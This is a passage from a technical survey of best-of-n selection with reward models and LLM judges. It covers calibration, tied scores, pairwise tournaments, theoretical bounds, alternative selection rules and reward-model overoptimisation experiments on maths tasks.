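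Ties lower this win rate. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which it levels off at 0.75 as n grows. This would happen with a policy that produces its best answer half the time. For large n, best-of-n almost always returns that answer, which beats the fresh sample half the time and ties with it the other half. A tie counts as half a win, so the win rate approaches 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

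### Calibrated scores that choose badly

The calibrated scorer described earlier gives every answer its prompt's average quality, so all n candidates tie. V(n) then stays at the policy's average quality no matter how many answers the system samples.

A calibrated scorer can do worse than random selection. Suppose two prompts, one hard and one easy, are equally common and have two answers each.

| Prompt | True quality | Score |
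|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two answers that score 0.7 have an average quality of 0.7, and the other two scores are exactly right, so the scorer is calibrated. But best-of-2 returns the worse answer to either prompt when given both.

This couldn't happen if the scores were calibrated for each prompt separately. A higher score would then mean higher average quality among that prompt's answers, so Q(u) would never fall as u rises, and Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) then can't fall as n grows. V(n) might stay flat, though, because a scorer that gives all of a prompt's answers their average quality is also calibrated for that prompt.

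Real judges can have a milder version of this problem. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 marked four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in its marks. Across all the answers, the marks had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference quality labels. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation was only 0.27, and choosing answers by these marks achieved only 21% of the possible gain over random choice. The labels are only a proxy for true quality, so the gap between the two correlations matters more than the exact figures.

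### When a coarse score loses the order

The invariance proof requires a strictly increasing function, so it doesn't cover rounding. If a judge gives only whole marks from 1 to 10, answers that deserve 7.6 and 8.4 both get 8, and best-of-n has to choose between them at random. Recalibrating the marks afterwards can't separate the two answers, because it gives equal marks equal scores.

How much tied scores reduce the quality of the selected answer depends on n and on how the scores bunch together. Suppose a policy's answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and an otherwise perfect judge sorts them into ten equally wide grades. Best-of-4 then gives an average quality of 0.797, barely below the 0.800 from a perfect ordering. With 64 samples it gives 0.950 instead of 0.985, and more samples can't raise it above 0.95, the average quality within the top grade. If the judge instead gives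 the top 40% of answers the same score, the limit falls to 0.80, which a perfect ordering reaches with four samples.

Landesberg calculated the effect for a judge with a fixed amount of noise, changing only the number of score levels. Recovery fell from 57.6% with continuous scores to 54.9% with 20 levels, 51.1% with 10 and 40.8% with 5.

A finer scale doesn't help if the judge doesn't use it. GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and it gave the same score to both answers in 67% of pairs from the same prompt. In a subsample of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of prompts. Averaging five GPT-5 scores per answer cut this to 29%, and accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%.

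*TrustJudge* (2025) proposes another remedy, which is to score each answer by the average of its possible marks, weighted by probability. A language model judge already computes a probability for each possible mark before giving one. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. The most likely mark is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6.

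*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that averages were more accurate than methods that return a whole-number mark. Both kinds of method were about equally accurate when the whole-number marks didn't tie, so ties explain most of the difference. Increasing the number of possible marks from 9 to 99 sharply reduced ties for most of the whole-number methods, but not for the one that picks the most likely mark.

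### Choosing without any scores

Since only the order matters, a system can skip scores and use a model to judge which of two answers is better. In a knockout tournament, the winner of each comparison advances until one answer remains. This takes n − 1 comparisons, because each one eliminates an answer. If every judgment is correct, the best answer never loses, so it wins.

The alternative to a knockout is to compare every pair and return the answer with the most wins. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested both methods for choosing among mathematical proofs, and both beat the average proof. Comparing all pairs might have kept improving beyond 16 candidates, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. With 16 candidates, it takes 120 comparisons, while a knockout takes 15.

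*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses a knockout tournament for best-of-n selection. To get numerical scores for training a policy with reinforcement learning, it uses a round-robin instead and converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

Whether comparing answers works better than scoring them is less clear. Guan and Du ran knockout tournaments among eight answers, with five prompted verifiers voting on each match, each looking at a different aspect such as edge cases or domain knowledge. On 150 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with answers from GPT-5.2, the tournament selected a correct answer 82.7% of the time. Having the same verifiers approve or reject each answer separately gave 78.0%, and a trained reward model gave 68.0%. But when the verifiers were asked only which solution was better, with the same number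 of votes, the tournament's accuracy was 69.3%. Much of its advantage therefore came from asking about specific aspects. Approval counts from five verifiers also tie easily, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

Landesberg's results are mixed as well. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the answers directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, mostly by removing ties. But when the judge chose among four answers by comparing all six pairs, recovery was lower than when it scored each answer separately (68.6% versus 79.8% for GPT-5, and 12.3% versus 26.2% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini). These four-answer tests used only 40 and 100 prompts.

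### When the preferences go in a circle

Scoring each answer always produces a consistent ranking, but comparing answers two at a time may not, because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such cycles in a language model's verdicts on chatbots. In a knockout between three answers that form a cycle, the winner is whichever answer sits out the first round. If C sits out, A beats B and then loses to C.

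Guan and Du found that 89% to 98% of triples had no cycles, depending on the verifier. They also redrew the brackets at random five times, which wouldn't change the winner if the verdicts formed a consistent ranking. Across these draws, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the examination problems ranged from 80.7% to 84.0%. The variation was larger relative to the mean in a chess task, where a chess engine rated the chosen moves in pawns. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rating ranged from 0.133 to 0.206, with a mean of 0.171.

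Cycles matter less when answers are simply acceptable or unacceptable. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that if the judge gets every comparison between an acceptable and an unacceptable answer right, the answer with the most wins is acceptable. With B unacceptable answers, every acceptable one has at least B wins. An unacceptable one can beat only the other unacceptable answers, so it has at most B − 1. Under the same condition, a knockout also picks an acceptable answer, because only another acceptable answer can eliminate an acceptable one. Cycles among the acceptable answers then affect which of them wins, but not whether the winner is acceptable.

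When quality is a matter of degree, choosing a winner requires a definition of winning. *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* (2026) lists several. The Copeland set contains the options with the most wins. The uncovered set contains the options that beat every other option, either directly or by beating an option that beats it. In a three-way cycle, both sets contain all three answers, so neither identifies a single winner.

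Cycles in people's preferences are a more serious problem than cycles in a judge's verdicts, because there may be no true order for a reward model to learn. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if each person's ranking is consistent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that giving each answer a single score forces these preferences into a ranking anyway. One alternative it describes is a maximal lottery, which chooses an answer at random with probabilities calculated from the majority preferences. If the three majorities are the same size, each answer has a one in three chance of being chosen.

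## What does a nearly correct ordering guarantee?

An order-correct reward model makes best-of-n optimal, but no real reward model is order-correct. A scorer with 98% pairwise accuracy can do almost as well as a perfect one or much worse than choosing at random, depending on which 2% of pairs it misorders.

### Two scorers with 98% accuracy

Suppose a scorer ranks a policy's answers perfectly, except that the worst 1% of answers get the highest scores. It misorders a pair only when exactly one of the two answers comes from that 1%, which happens in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of pairs. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore about 98%.

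Best-of-n returns one of the worst answers whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table also shows the average quality of the chosen answer if the policy's answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1.

| Samples (n) | Chance of returning one of the worst 1% | Average quality with this scorer | Average quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
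| 4 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 9% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Quality peaks at nine samples. With 64, best-of-n is barely better than taking the policy's first answer, and with 256 it almost always returns a terrible one.

A second scorer might also rank answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst fifth in random order. Both answers come from the worst fifth in 4% of pairs, and the scorer gets half of those wrong, so its accuracy is 98% too. But its mistakes affect best-of-n only if every sampled answer comes from the worst fifth. That happens once in 625 prompts with four samples, and practically never with 16.

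Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two scorers differ only in the quality of the answers in their top-scoring fraction d. Then the average quality they get from best-of-n differs by at most

(range of quality) × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)

which is never more than n × d times the range. A defect in the top fraction d therefore has little effect until n gets close to 1/d.

Rare defects in a reward model's ranking are hard to find by testing. If one answer in 10,000 is flawed but scores higher than every sound answer, pairwise accuracy can still be 99.98%, and a developer who scores 100 test answers has a 99% chance of seeing no flawed ones. Best-of-10 would return a flawed answer for about 0.1% of prompts, but best-of-10,000 would return one for 63%. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite pool of test answers can show that quality keeps rising when n exceeds the pool's size.

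### Guarantees from accurate scores

Accurate scores can give a stronger guarantee than accurate ordering. Suppose every score is within e of true quality. Let b be the best answer in the sample and c the one best-of-n chooses. Then

q(c) ≥ r(c) − e ≥ r(b) − e ≥ q(b) − 2e

The first and last steps hold because no score is off by more than e, and the middle one because c has the highest score. So the chosen answer is at most 2e worse than the best candidate, and n doesn't appear in the bound. The scorer can still put answers in the wrong order, but only when their quality differs by 2e or less. Scorer B in the earlier example was off by at most 0.17, which guarantees a loss of no more than 0.34. Its actual loss was 0.3, close to that limit.

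Nobody can check the largest error over everything a language model might write, but a developer can estimate the average error from a sample. The usual measure is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error over the policy's answers. From here on, e refers to this error instead of the largest one.

The chain of inequalities still works for a single sample if we replace e with the largest error among its n answers, so the loss is at most twice that largest error. The largest squared error can't exceed the sum of all n squared errors, which averages ne². Since the average of a quantity is never more than the square root of its average square, the largest error averages at most e√n. This gives

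expected loss ≤ 2e√n

With e = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.2 for four samples and 0.4 for 16. At 100 samples it reaches 1, the full length of the scale, so it no longer guarantees anything.

A scorer can have a small root-mean-square error and still make large errors on a few answers. When those errors are upward, best-of-n tends to select those answers. For instance, a scorer that overrates one answer in 64 by 0.4 and scores the rest perfectly has a root-mean-square error of only 0.05, but a sample of 64 contains at least one overrated answer 63% of the time.

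Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, connect the two guarantees with an adjustable measure of error:

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · error²)]

When β is close to zero, this is the ordinary mean squared error. As β increases, larger errors get more weight, until only the largest one counts. Their bound for best-of-n depends on the largest error and stays finite as n grows, like the 2e guarantee. They also study a "soft" best-of-n, which picks at random from the sample but gives higher-scoring outputs a greater chance, and find that it helps most when the reward model is poor.

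### Guarantees from accurate ordering

Let p be the pairwise error, which is 1 minus pairwise accuracy. A pair that ties on score but not on quality, or on quality but not on score, counts as half an error. A small p limits how much win rate best-of-n can lose.

Best-of-n can only return an answer that appears in the sample, so it makes any particular answer at most n times as likely as the policy does. Suppose we compare the chosen answer with a fresh one from the same policy. The scorer misjudges a comparison between two ordinary answers with probability p, so it misjudges this one with probability at most np. If there are no ties, the chosen answer outscores the fresh one with probability n/(n + 1), as in the previous section. It is truly better with probability at least

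n/(n + 1) − np

The first term is what a perfect selector would achieve, so the scorer's mistakes cost at most np.

To guarantee a win rate above the 50% that a single random answer achieves, the bound requires pairwise accuracy above 92.5% with four samples, 97.2% with 16 and 99.2% with 64. The matched reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained had accuracies of about 76%. With four samples, np is then 0.96, more than the 0.80 win rate of a perfect selector, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reward models like these can still improve answers through best-of-n, but only because their mistakes are not in the worst possible places, which the accuracy figure alone can't establish.

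A bound on win rate also doesn't limit how bad a wrong choice can be, because a lost comparison counts the same whether the chosen answer is slightly clumsy or dangerous. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that for any selection method and any pairwise error above zero, the loss in expected quality can be arbitrarily large. In their construction, the scorer gives the same top score to a group of answers, a small part of which is worthless, so the scores can't separate the worthless answers from the others. Making the others more valuable increases the loss from picking a worthless one, but it doesn't change the order of any pair, so p stays the same.

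That argument works only if quality has no upper limit. If quality lies in a known range, p gives a rough bound on the expected loss. Best-of-n misses the best answer only if the scorer misorders some pair of the n outputs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability of a miss is at most n(n − 1)p/2. A miss loses at most the whole range, so for a 98% accurate scorer and four outputs, the expected loss is at most 12% of the range. With 11 outputs, the bound exceeds the whole range.

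### The case against best-of-n

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) examine whether another method could do better with the same answers and scores. They assume that the scorer has a small root-mean-square error e. A method's loss is how far its expected quality falls below that of a comparator, an imagined better policy such as one that writes only the top 1% of the original policy's answers.

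How hard a comparator is to match depends on its coverage, C. C is how many times as likely the comparator is to write an answer as the original policy is, averaged over the comparator's answers. A comparator that writes only the top 1% of the original policy's answers makes each of them 100 times as likely, so its C is 100.

If quality runs from 0 to R, the loss from best-of-n is at most about

R·C/n + e√n

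leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. At the best compromise, the loss is proportional to e^(2/3).

Huang and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee a loss much below e√C, which is proportional to e. When e is small, e^(2/3) is much larger than e. For example, if e is 0.001, e^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large. They also construct problems on which best-of-n cannot do better than e^(2/3) at any n, so a tighter proof would not close the gap.

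They blame the double role of n, which sets both the amount of searching and the exposure to scoring errors. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It gives each answer a weight

w(y) = max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

and aims to return each answer with w(y) times its original probability. A developer chooses β, and the algorithm then finds the cut-off λ that makes the average weight equal to 1. Answers that score below λ get no weight, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line with the score. To apply the weights, the algorithm goes through the sampled answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

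Unlike best-of-n, this rule depends on the sizes of the scores. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and β is 0.1. The cut-off is then 0.55 and the weights are 0, 0, 0.5 and 3.5, so the target probabilities are 12.5% for the third answer and 87.5% for the fourth. Squaring the scores keeps their order, but with the same β the fourth answer would get all the weight.

The weights come from maximising the expected score minus a penalty, β times half the average of (w − 1)². This average is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. The penalty helps because the average scoring error on the returned answers is at most

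e × √(average of w²)

For best-of-n, the average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, so the possible error grows with n. Under the new rule, β limits this error however many answers the system samples. With the best β, the rule's loss is proportional to e√C, which matches the theoretical limit. But the best β depends on e and C, which a developer usually won't know, so β still needs tuning.

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the new rule, using 8,192 samples per question and the best β they found for the new rule. When the language model Mistral-7B answered school maths problems, best-of-n with the smallest of four reward models cut accuracy by 12% relative to Mistral-7B's average answer, while the new rule raised it by 4%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 64% and the new rule raised it by 53%. When they also tuned n, the two methods performed similarly.

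Their explanation is that every answer in these tests was either right or wrong. A policy that writes only correct answers then makes each of them more likely by the same factor, which is 5 if a fifth of the original answers are correct. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal in this case. They expect a larger difference when answers vary in quality by degree, for example if markers also assessed the reasoning in a proof, but leave testing this to future work.

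### The case for best-of-n

Sriraman and Block object to assuming that a scorer has small squared error, because doubling every score changes that error but not the answer that best-of-n returns. Developers also train most reward models on comparisons, so there may be no true numerical quality to measure the error against. Sriraman and Block instead assume a small pairwise error p and judge methods by win rate against a fresh answer from the same policy.

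Their measure of a comparator's difficulty is the excess at M: the part of the comparator's probability that lies above M times the original policy's. For the policy that writes only the top 1% of answers, the excess is 75% at M = 25 and zero at M = 100. The loss in win rate from best-of-n is then at most about

n·p·log(1/p) + (excess at n/log(1/p))

As before, one term grows with n and the other shrinks. But here no method can guarantee a loss much below the smallest possible value of M·p plus the excess at M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this apart from the logarithm, so by this measure a cleverer rule could do little better.

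Making n too large still does harm. Their remedy, which is simpler than the chi-squared rule, is to sort the n answers by score and return one at random from the top n/M. With 1,000 samples and M = 10, the system picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring answers. Drawing more samples locates the top tenth more precisely but doesn't make the selection more extreme. The loss is at most about the sum of M·p, the excess at M, and 1/n, so n no longer multiplies the scorer's error.

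This rule uses only ranks, even though Sriraman and Block derive it by maximising the expected score, which depends on the sizes of the scores, minus a penalty on the excess. When the penalty is large enough, the solution is always to pick with equal probability from the top fraction.

The rule does better than best-of-n on the scorer that put the worst 1% of answers on top. With M = 10 and many samples, it returns one of those answers 10% of the time, and average quality is about 0.86. Best-of-n's average quality peaked at 0.82 and fell to 0.08 with 256 samples. If the scorer is perfect, the rule does worse than best-of-n, averaging 0.95 when best-of-n would get close to 1.

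The chi-squared rule needs actual scores, so suppose this scorer gives the worst 1% a score of 1 and every other answer its true quality. The chi-squared rule then averages 0.85 with the best β, and the top-fraction rule, which uses only ranks, averages 0.87 with the best M. For this defect, ranks alone are enough to recover most of the lost quality.

### Why the results do not conflict

Block co-wrote both papers. Both sets of theorems can be right because they rest on different assumptions and concern different losses.

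Neither kind of error implies the other. Scorer A in the earlier example had a very large squared error but no pairwise error. Conversely, Sriraman and Block describe a policy that produces many answers of almost equal quality, and a scorer with a little random noise. If 90% of the answers differ by no more than half the size of the noise, the scorer misorders at least 20% of all pairs, however small the noise is. The squared error can still be close to zero because the misordered answers are almost equal in quality.

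The choice between expected quality and win rate matters most for rare, exceptional answers. An answer at the 99.99th percentile of quality beats a newly sampled one 99.99% of the time, less than one percentage point more often than an answer at the 99th percentile does. But it may be far better in quality, for example if it is a complete proof and the 99th-percentile answer is a promising but incomplete one. According to Sriraman and Block, the earlier proof that best-of-n is suboptimal relies on rare, high-value answers, which barely affect win rate.

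The chi-squared rule's advantage can reverse on win rate. Sriraman and Block construct cases where it loses many times more than the top-fraction rule, even with the best possible β.

The two measures agree when each answer is either right or wrong. If the policy is right with probability s and the chosen answer is right with probability a, the win rate is ½ + (a − s)/2, counting ties as half, so for a fixed policy it rises with a. Both papers find that a well-tuned best-of-n is near-optimal.

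Expected quality is the better measure when quality has a meaningful scale and the size of a mistake matters, as with money lost or harm done. Accurate score gaps then help, because a rule that uses them can beat best-of-n. But the chi-squared rule doesn't need the right overall level for each prompt, because adding 100 to all of a prompt's scores raises λ by 100 and leaves the weights unchanged. So a reward model trained only on comparisons could support this rule if its score gaps tracked the gaps in true quality and one unit of score meant the same amount of quality for every prompt.

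Win rate makes more sense when comparisons are the only evidence of quality, or when the aim is to produce the answer people prefer. It is less useful for deciding whether to sample more, because a perfect selector wins 98.5% of comparisons with 64 samples, so further sampling can add at most 1.5 points.

Public evaluations often compare answers with those of a different, stronger model. Sriraman and Block extend their bound to this case, but the scoring-error term is multiplied by a factor L, the largest ratio between the other model's probability of giving an answer and the policy's. If the stronger model regularly writes answers that the policy would produce once in a million attempts, L is huge and the bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful.

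### When there is no true order

Both papers assume that each answer has a true quality, which fails if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) drops this assumption and treats selection as a game between two policies, won by the one whose answer people prefer. Its method, Best-of-Nash, samples n answers and uses a preference model to estimate how often people would prefer each answer to each other answer. It then calculates a maximal lottery, which assigns each answer a probability of being picked so that, by those estimates, no answer in the sample would beat the pick more than half the time.

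Here the size of each majority matters as well as its direction. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. The lottery picks B two-thirds of the time and A and C one-sixth each. If the three majorities were equal, it would pick each answer a third of the time. But when one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so the directions are enough.

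Hosseini and colleagues measure the preference model's error as the root-mean-square error in its predicted probabilities. They prove that an opponent's advantage over their method is at most proportional to this error times a "universal" coverage, and that no method can guarantee substantially less. Universal coverage is calculated for the hardest possible opponent, which could be one that always writes the policy's rarest answer. If the policy writes some answer once in a million attempts, universal coverage is at least a million, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the predicted probabilities are almost perfect. Language models can write a vast number of rare answers, so the theorem is mainly informative for policies that choose among a few answers.

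## When does choosing from more candidates make the chosen answer worse?

Best-of-n tends to pick answers that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where bidders misjudge an item's value and the winner overpays because the highest bid tends to come from someone who guessed too high. Similarly, the top score in a large sample is usually an overestimate. An overrated answer can still be better than a random one, so overoptimisation happens only if the true quality of the chosen answer falls as n grows.

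Whether it falls depends on Q(u), the average quality of answers at score quantile u. Gui and colleagues show that one more candidate changes the expected quality of best-of-n by

∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra answer changes the selection only if it outscores all the others. The first n answers all score below quantile u with probability uⁿ, and the new one scores above it with probability 1 − u, so the new answer moves the selection past u with probability uⁿ(1 − u). If Q(u) is the expected quality of answers at quantile u, the extra answer changes the expected quality of the selection by the integral of uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u). Because uⁿ(1 − u) is never negative, the extra answer can make the selection worse on average only if Q falls somewhere. uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of the tenth answer depends mostly on how quality changes around the 90th percentile of scores, and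 the effect of the hundredth on how it changes around the 99th.

Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded measure of quality, best-of-n must follow one of four patterns as the number of candidates grows: quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. This needs an extra condition, because quality can also rise, fall and rise again. For example, suppose an answer has quality 1 if its reward score's quantile is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.9999, and quality 0 otherwise. Average quality is then 0.40 with one candidate, 0.60 with three, 0.01 with 100 and over 0.99 with 100,000.

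Gui and colleagues prove a version with the missing condition. In their version, the quality of best-of-n's answer has no more turning points as n grows than Q has. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer can safely stop at the first n where another candidate doesn't help. Q might have several peaks when it is an average over many prompts, for example if quality peaks early on easy prompts and late on hard ones.

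### Errors that are independent of quality

To explain why Q might fall, Gui and colleagues start with a simple model in which each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error that is independent of quality. Quality is bounded above and below. What happens to Q then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

If a policy's answers are right (quality 1) half the time and wrong (quality 0) otherwise, a score of 5 could come from a right answer with an error of 4 or a wrong answer with an error of 5. The odds that an answer with score s is right are p(s − 1) to p(s), where p is the probability density of the errors. The table gives the probability that the answer is right for three common distributions of the errors: a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, which produces extreme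 values much more often than the other two.

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

As Gaussian errors get larger, they become rarer by a growing factor. An error of 5 is 90 times less likely than an error of 4, so a score of 5 almost certainly belongs to a right answer. Higher scores are even stronger evidence, so adding candidates keeps helping, but the improvement is slow because the highest of n Gaussian errors grows only with the square root of log n.

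With Laplace errors, an error one unit larger is always about 2.7 times less likely. A score of 100 is therefore no better evidence than a score of 2, and best-of-n levels off at 73%.

With Student's t errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score is very weak evidence of the answer's quality. Best-of-n improves at first, while the top scores are still moderate, and then falls back towards 50%, the result of picking at random. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 11 with 3 degrees of freedom and 22 to 24 with 5. Tripling every error lowers the peak performance but barely changes the best n.

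The same argument works when quality varies by degree. Let λ be the rate at which log p falls per unit of error when errors are very large. The average quality of the highest-scoring answers then approaches

E[q·e^(λq)] / E[e^(λq)]

where q is the quality of a random answer. For Gaussian errors λ is infinite, and the expression approaches the best possible quality. For Laplace errors it is a fixed number, which gives a plateau. For Student's t errors it is zero, and the expression is just the policy's average quality.

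In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already proved a similar result for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are too common for any exponential curve to bound. They considered picking at random from all answers that score above a threshold, rather than best-of-n, as the threshold rises without limit. If the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, the selected answers end up no better than average. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected answers grows without limit.

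A more accurate scorer delays the fall in quality but doesn't prevent it. Gui and colleagues simulated up to 512 candidates with qualities spread evenly from −1.73 to 1.73. With very heavy-tailed errors (2.5 degrees of freedom) and a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, average quality peaked at 12 candidates and then fell by 0.50. With a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at 32 candidates and then fell by 0.30. With nearly Gaussian errors (30 degrees of freedom), quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory predicts that it eventually falls.

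A scorer that only passes or fails answers can also level off, because it can't separate the answers it passes. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, show that wrong passes and wrong failures have very different effects. If a fraction p of answers are right, and the scorer passes all of those plus a fraction α of the wrong ones, best-of-n can't exceed

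p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If a fifth of the answers are right, and a scorer passes all of those and a tenth of the wrong ones, the chance of choosing a right answer approaches 71% as the number of samples grows. A scorer that fails half of the right answers but never passes a wrong one approaches 100%, though it needs more samples to get there.

### Errors that are larger for bad answers

A reward model's errors may depend on the quality of the answer. For instance, right answers to a maths problem might all look much the same, while wrong ones range from obvious nonsense to very convincing arguments. Scores for wrong answers would then vary more than scores for right ones.

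Suppose half the answers are right, and scores are Gaussian, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. An answer that scores 2 has a 67% chance of being right. That chance falls to 45% at a score of 3, 14% at 4, and 1.5% at 5. The scorer still ranks a right answer above a wrong one 67% of the time, but almost all answers with the very highest scores are wrong, so best-of-n with enough candidates is right far less often than a random pick.

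This happens because the logarithm of a Gaussian density with mean m and standard deviation σ is −(s − m)²/(2σ²), plus terms that don't depend on s. At very high scores, the s² term outweighs the others, and its coefficient depends on σ but not on m. Gui and colleagues prove that as n grows, the quality of the chosen answer approaches whichever quality level has the most variable errors. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than random selection.

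They also simulated this case, with the scorer's errors largest for the worst answers. In four of six settings, the quality of the chosen answers peaked somewhere between 4 and 32 candidates and then clearly fell. The largest fall was 1.94, on the same scale from −1.73 to 1.73. Even a fall that size from the top of the scale would end below 0, the average for a random pick, so the chosen answers in that setting had become worse than random. In one of the four settings, the scorer's pairwise accuracy was 83%, better than many real reward models achieve.

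Kwa and colleagues suspect that overoptimisation in practice comes from this general kind of dependence between error and quality, not from heavy tails. They used the reward model Starling-7B to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly Gaussian. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest scores. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, although 16,000 texts can't rule out rarer extremes. If such errors were also independent of quality, optimisation shouldn't have lowered quality in earlier experiments, but it did.

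### Experiments with a larger reward model as the judge

The best-known of those experiments is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced human annotators with one fixed reward model and trained other reward models on its preferences. The fixed model's score served as the "true" quality of an answer, which they could therefore measure for any number of answers.

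"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that as the number of candidates grew, quality rose at first and then stalled or fell. The paper plots quality against the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the original policy. For best-of-n, this is conventionally calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 candidates and 3.6 for 100. The early gains grew roughly with the square root of the divergence. The shape of the curve changed smoothly with the reward model's size, so peak quality could be predicted for other sizes.

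Khalaf and colleagues used a similar design, with reward models of only 44 million parameters and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, quality again peaked and then fell. When a reward model always disagreed with the larger reward model, choosing an answer at random worked best.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a more recent version with stronger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest quality reached at any number of candidates.

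This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but clearly worse for the two larger ones. The study's theory also implies that more preference data makes it worth sampling more candidates, because a reward model trained on little data runs out of useful information for choosing between them sooner. The study measures the highest quality reached before any decline, so it doesn't settle how harmful overoptimisation is for newer reward models.

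All these experiments treat a large reward model's scores as the truth. If the large and small models overrate the same answers, selecting those answers counts as an improvement.

### Maths answers in an unusual format

Gui and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks with checkable answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school maths problems (GSM8K). Four reward models (Tulu-3 8B and three Skywork-V2 models from 2025) scored each answer twice, once as a reply to the question and once alone, as if the user had written it.

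The fall in accuracy was statistically clear in only one of the 16 combinations of model, task and format. In that combination, Tulu was given the MATH-500 answers alone, and accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6.0 percentage points lower at 256. With the usual format, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates, and the later fall was too small to distinguish from zero.

One explanation is that a reward model can't judge an answer without the question. To test this, the researchers kept the usual format but replaced the question with either a note saying it had been omitted or a different question. The table shows the results for Tulu on MATH-500.

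| What Tulu saw | Pairwise accuracy | Best n | Fall from best n to 256, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer alone, as a user message | 58% | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Omitted question and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

Selection worked almost as well as usual when the question was omitted but the format was unchanged, so the missing question doesn't explain the failure by itself. The change in format probably contributed. A preference for long answers doesn't explain the failure either, because the highest-scoring answers in the failed test were slightly shorter than the rest. They were also less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer.

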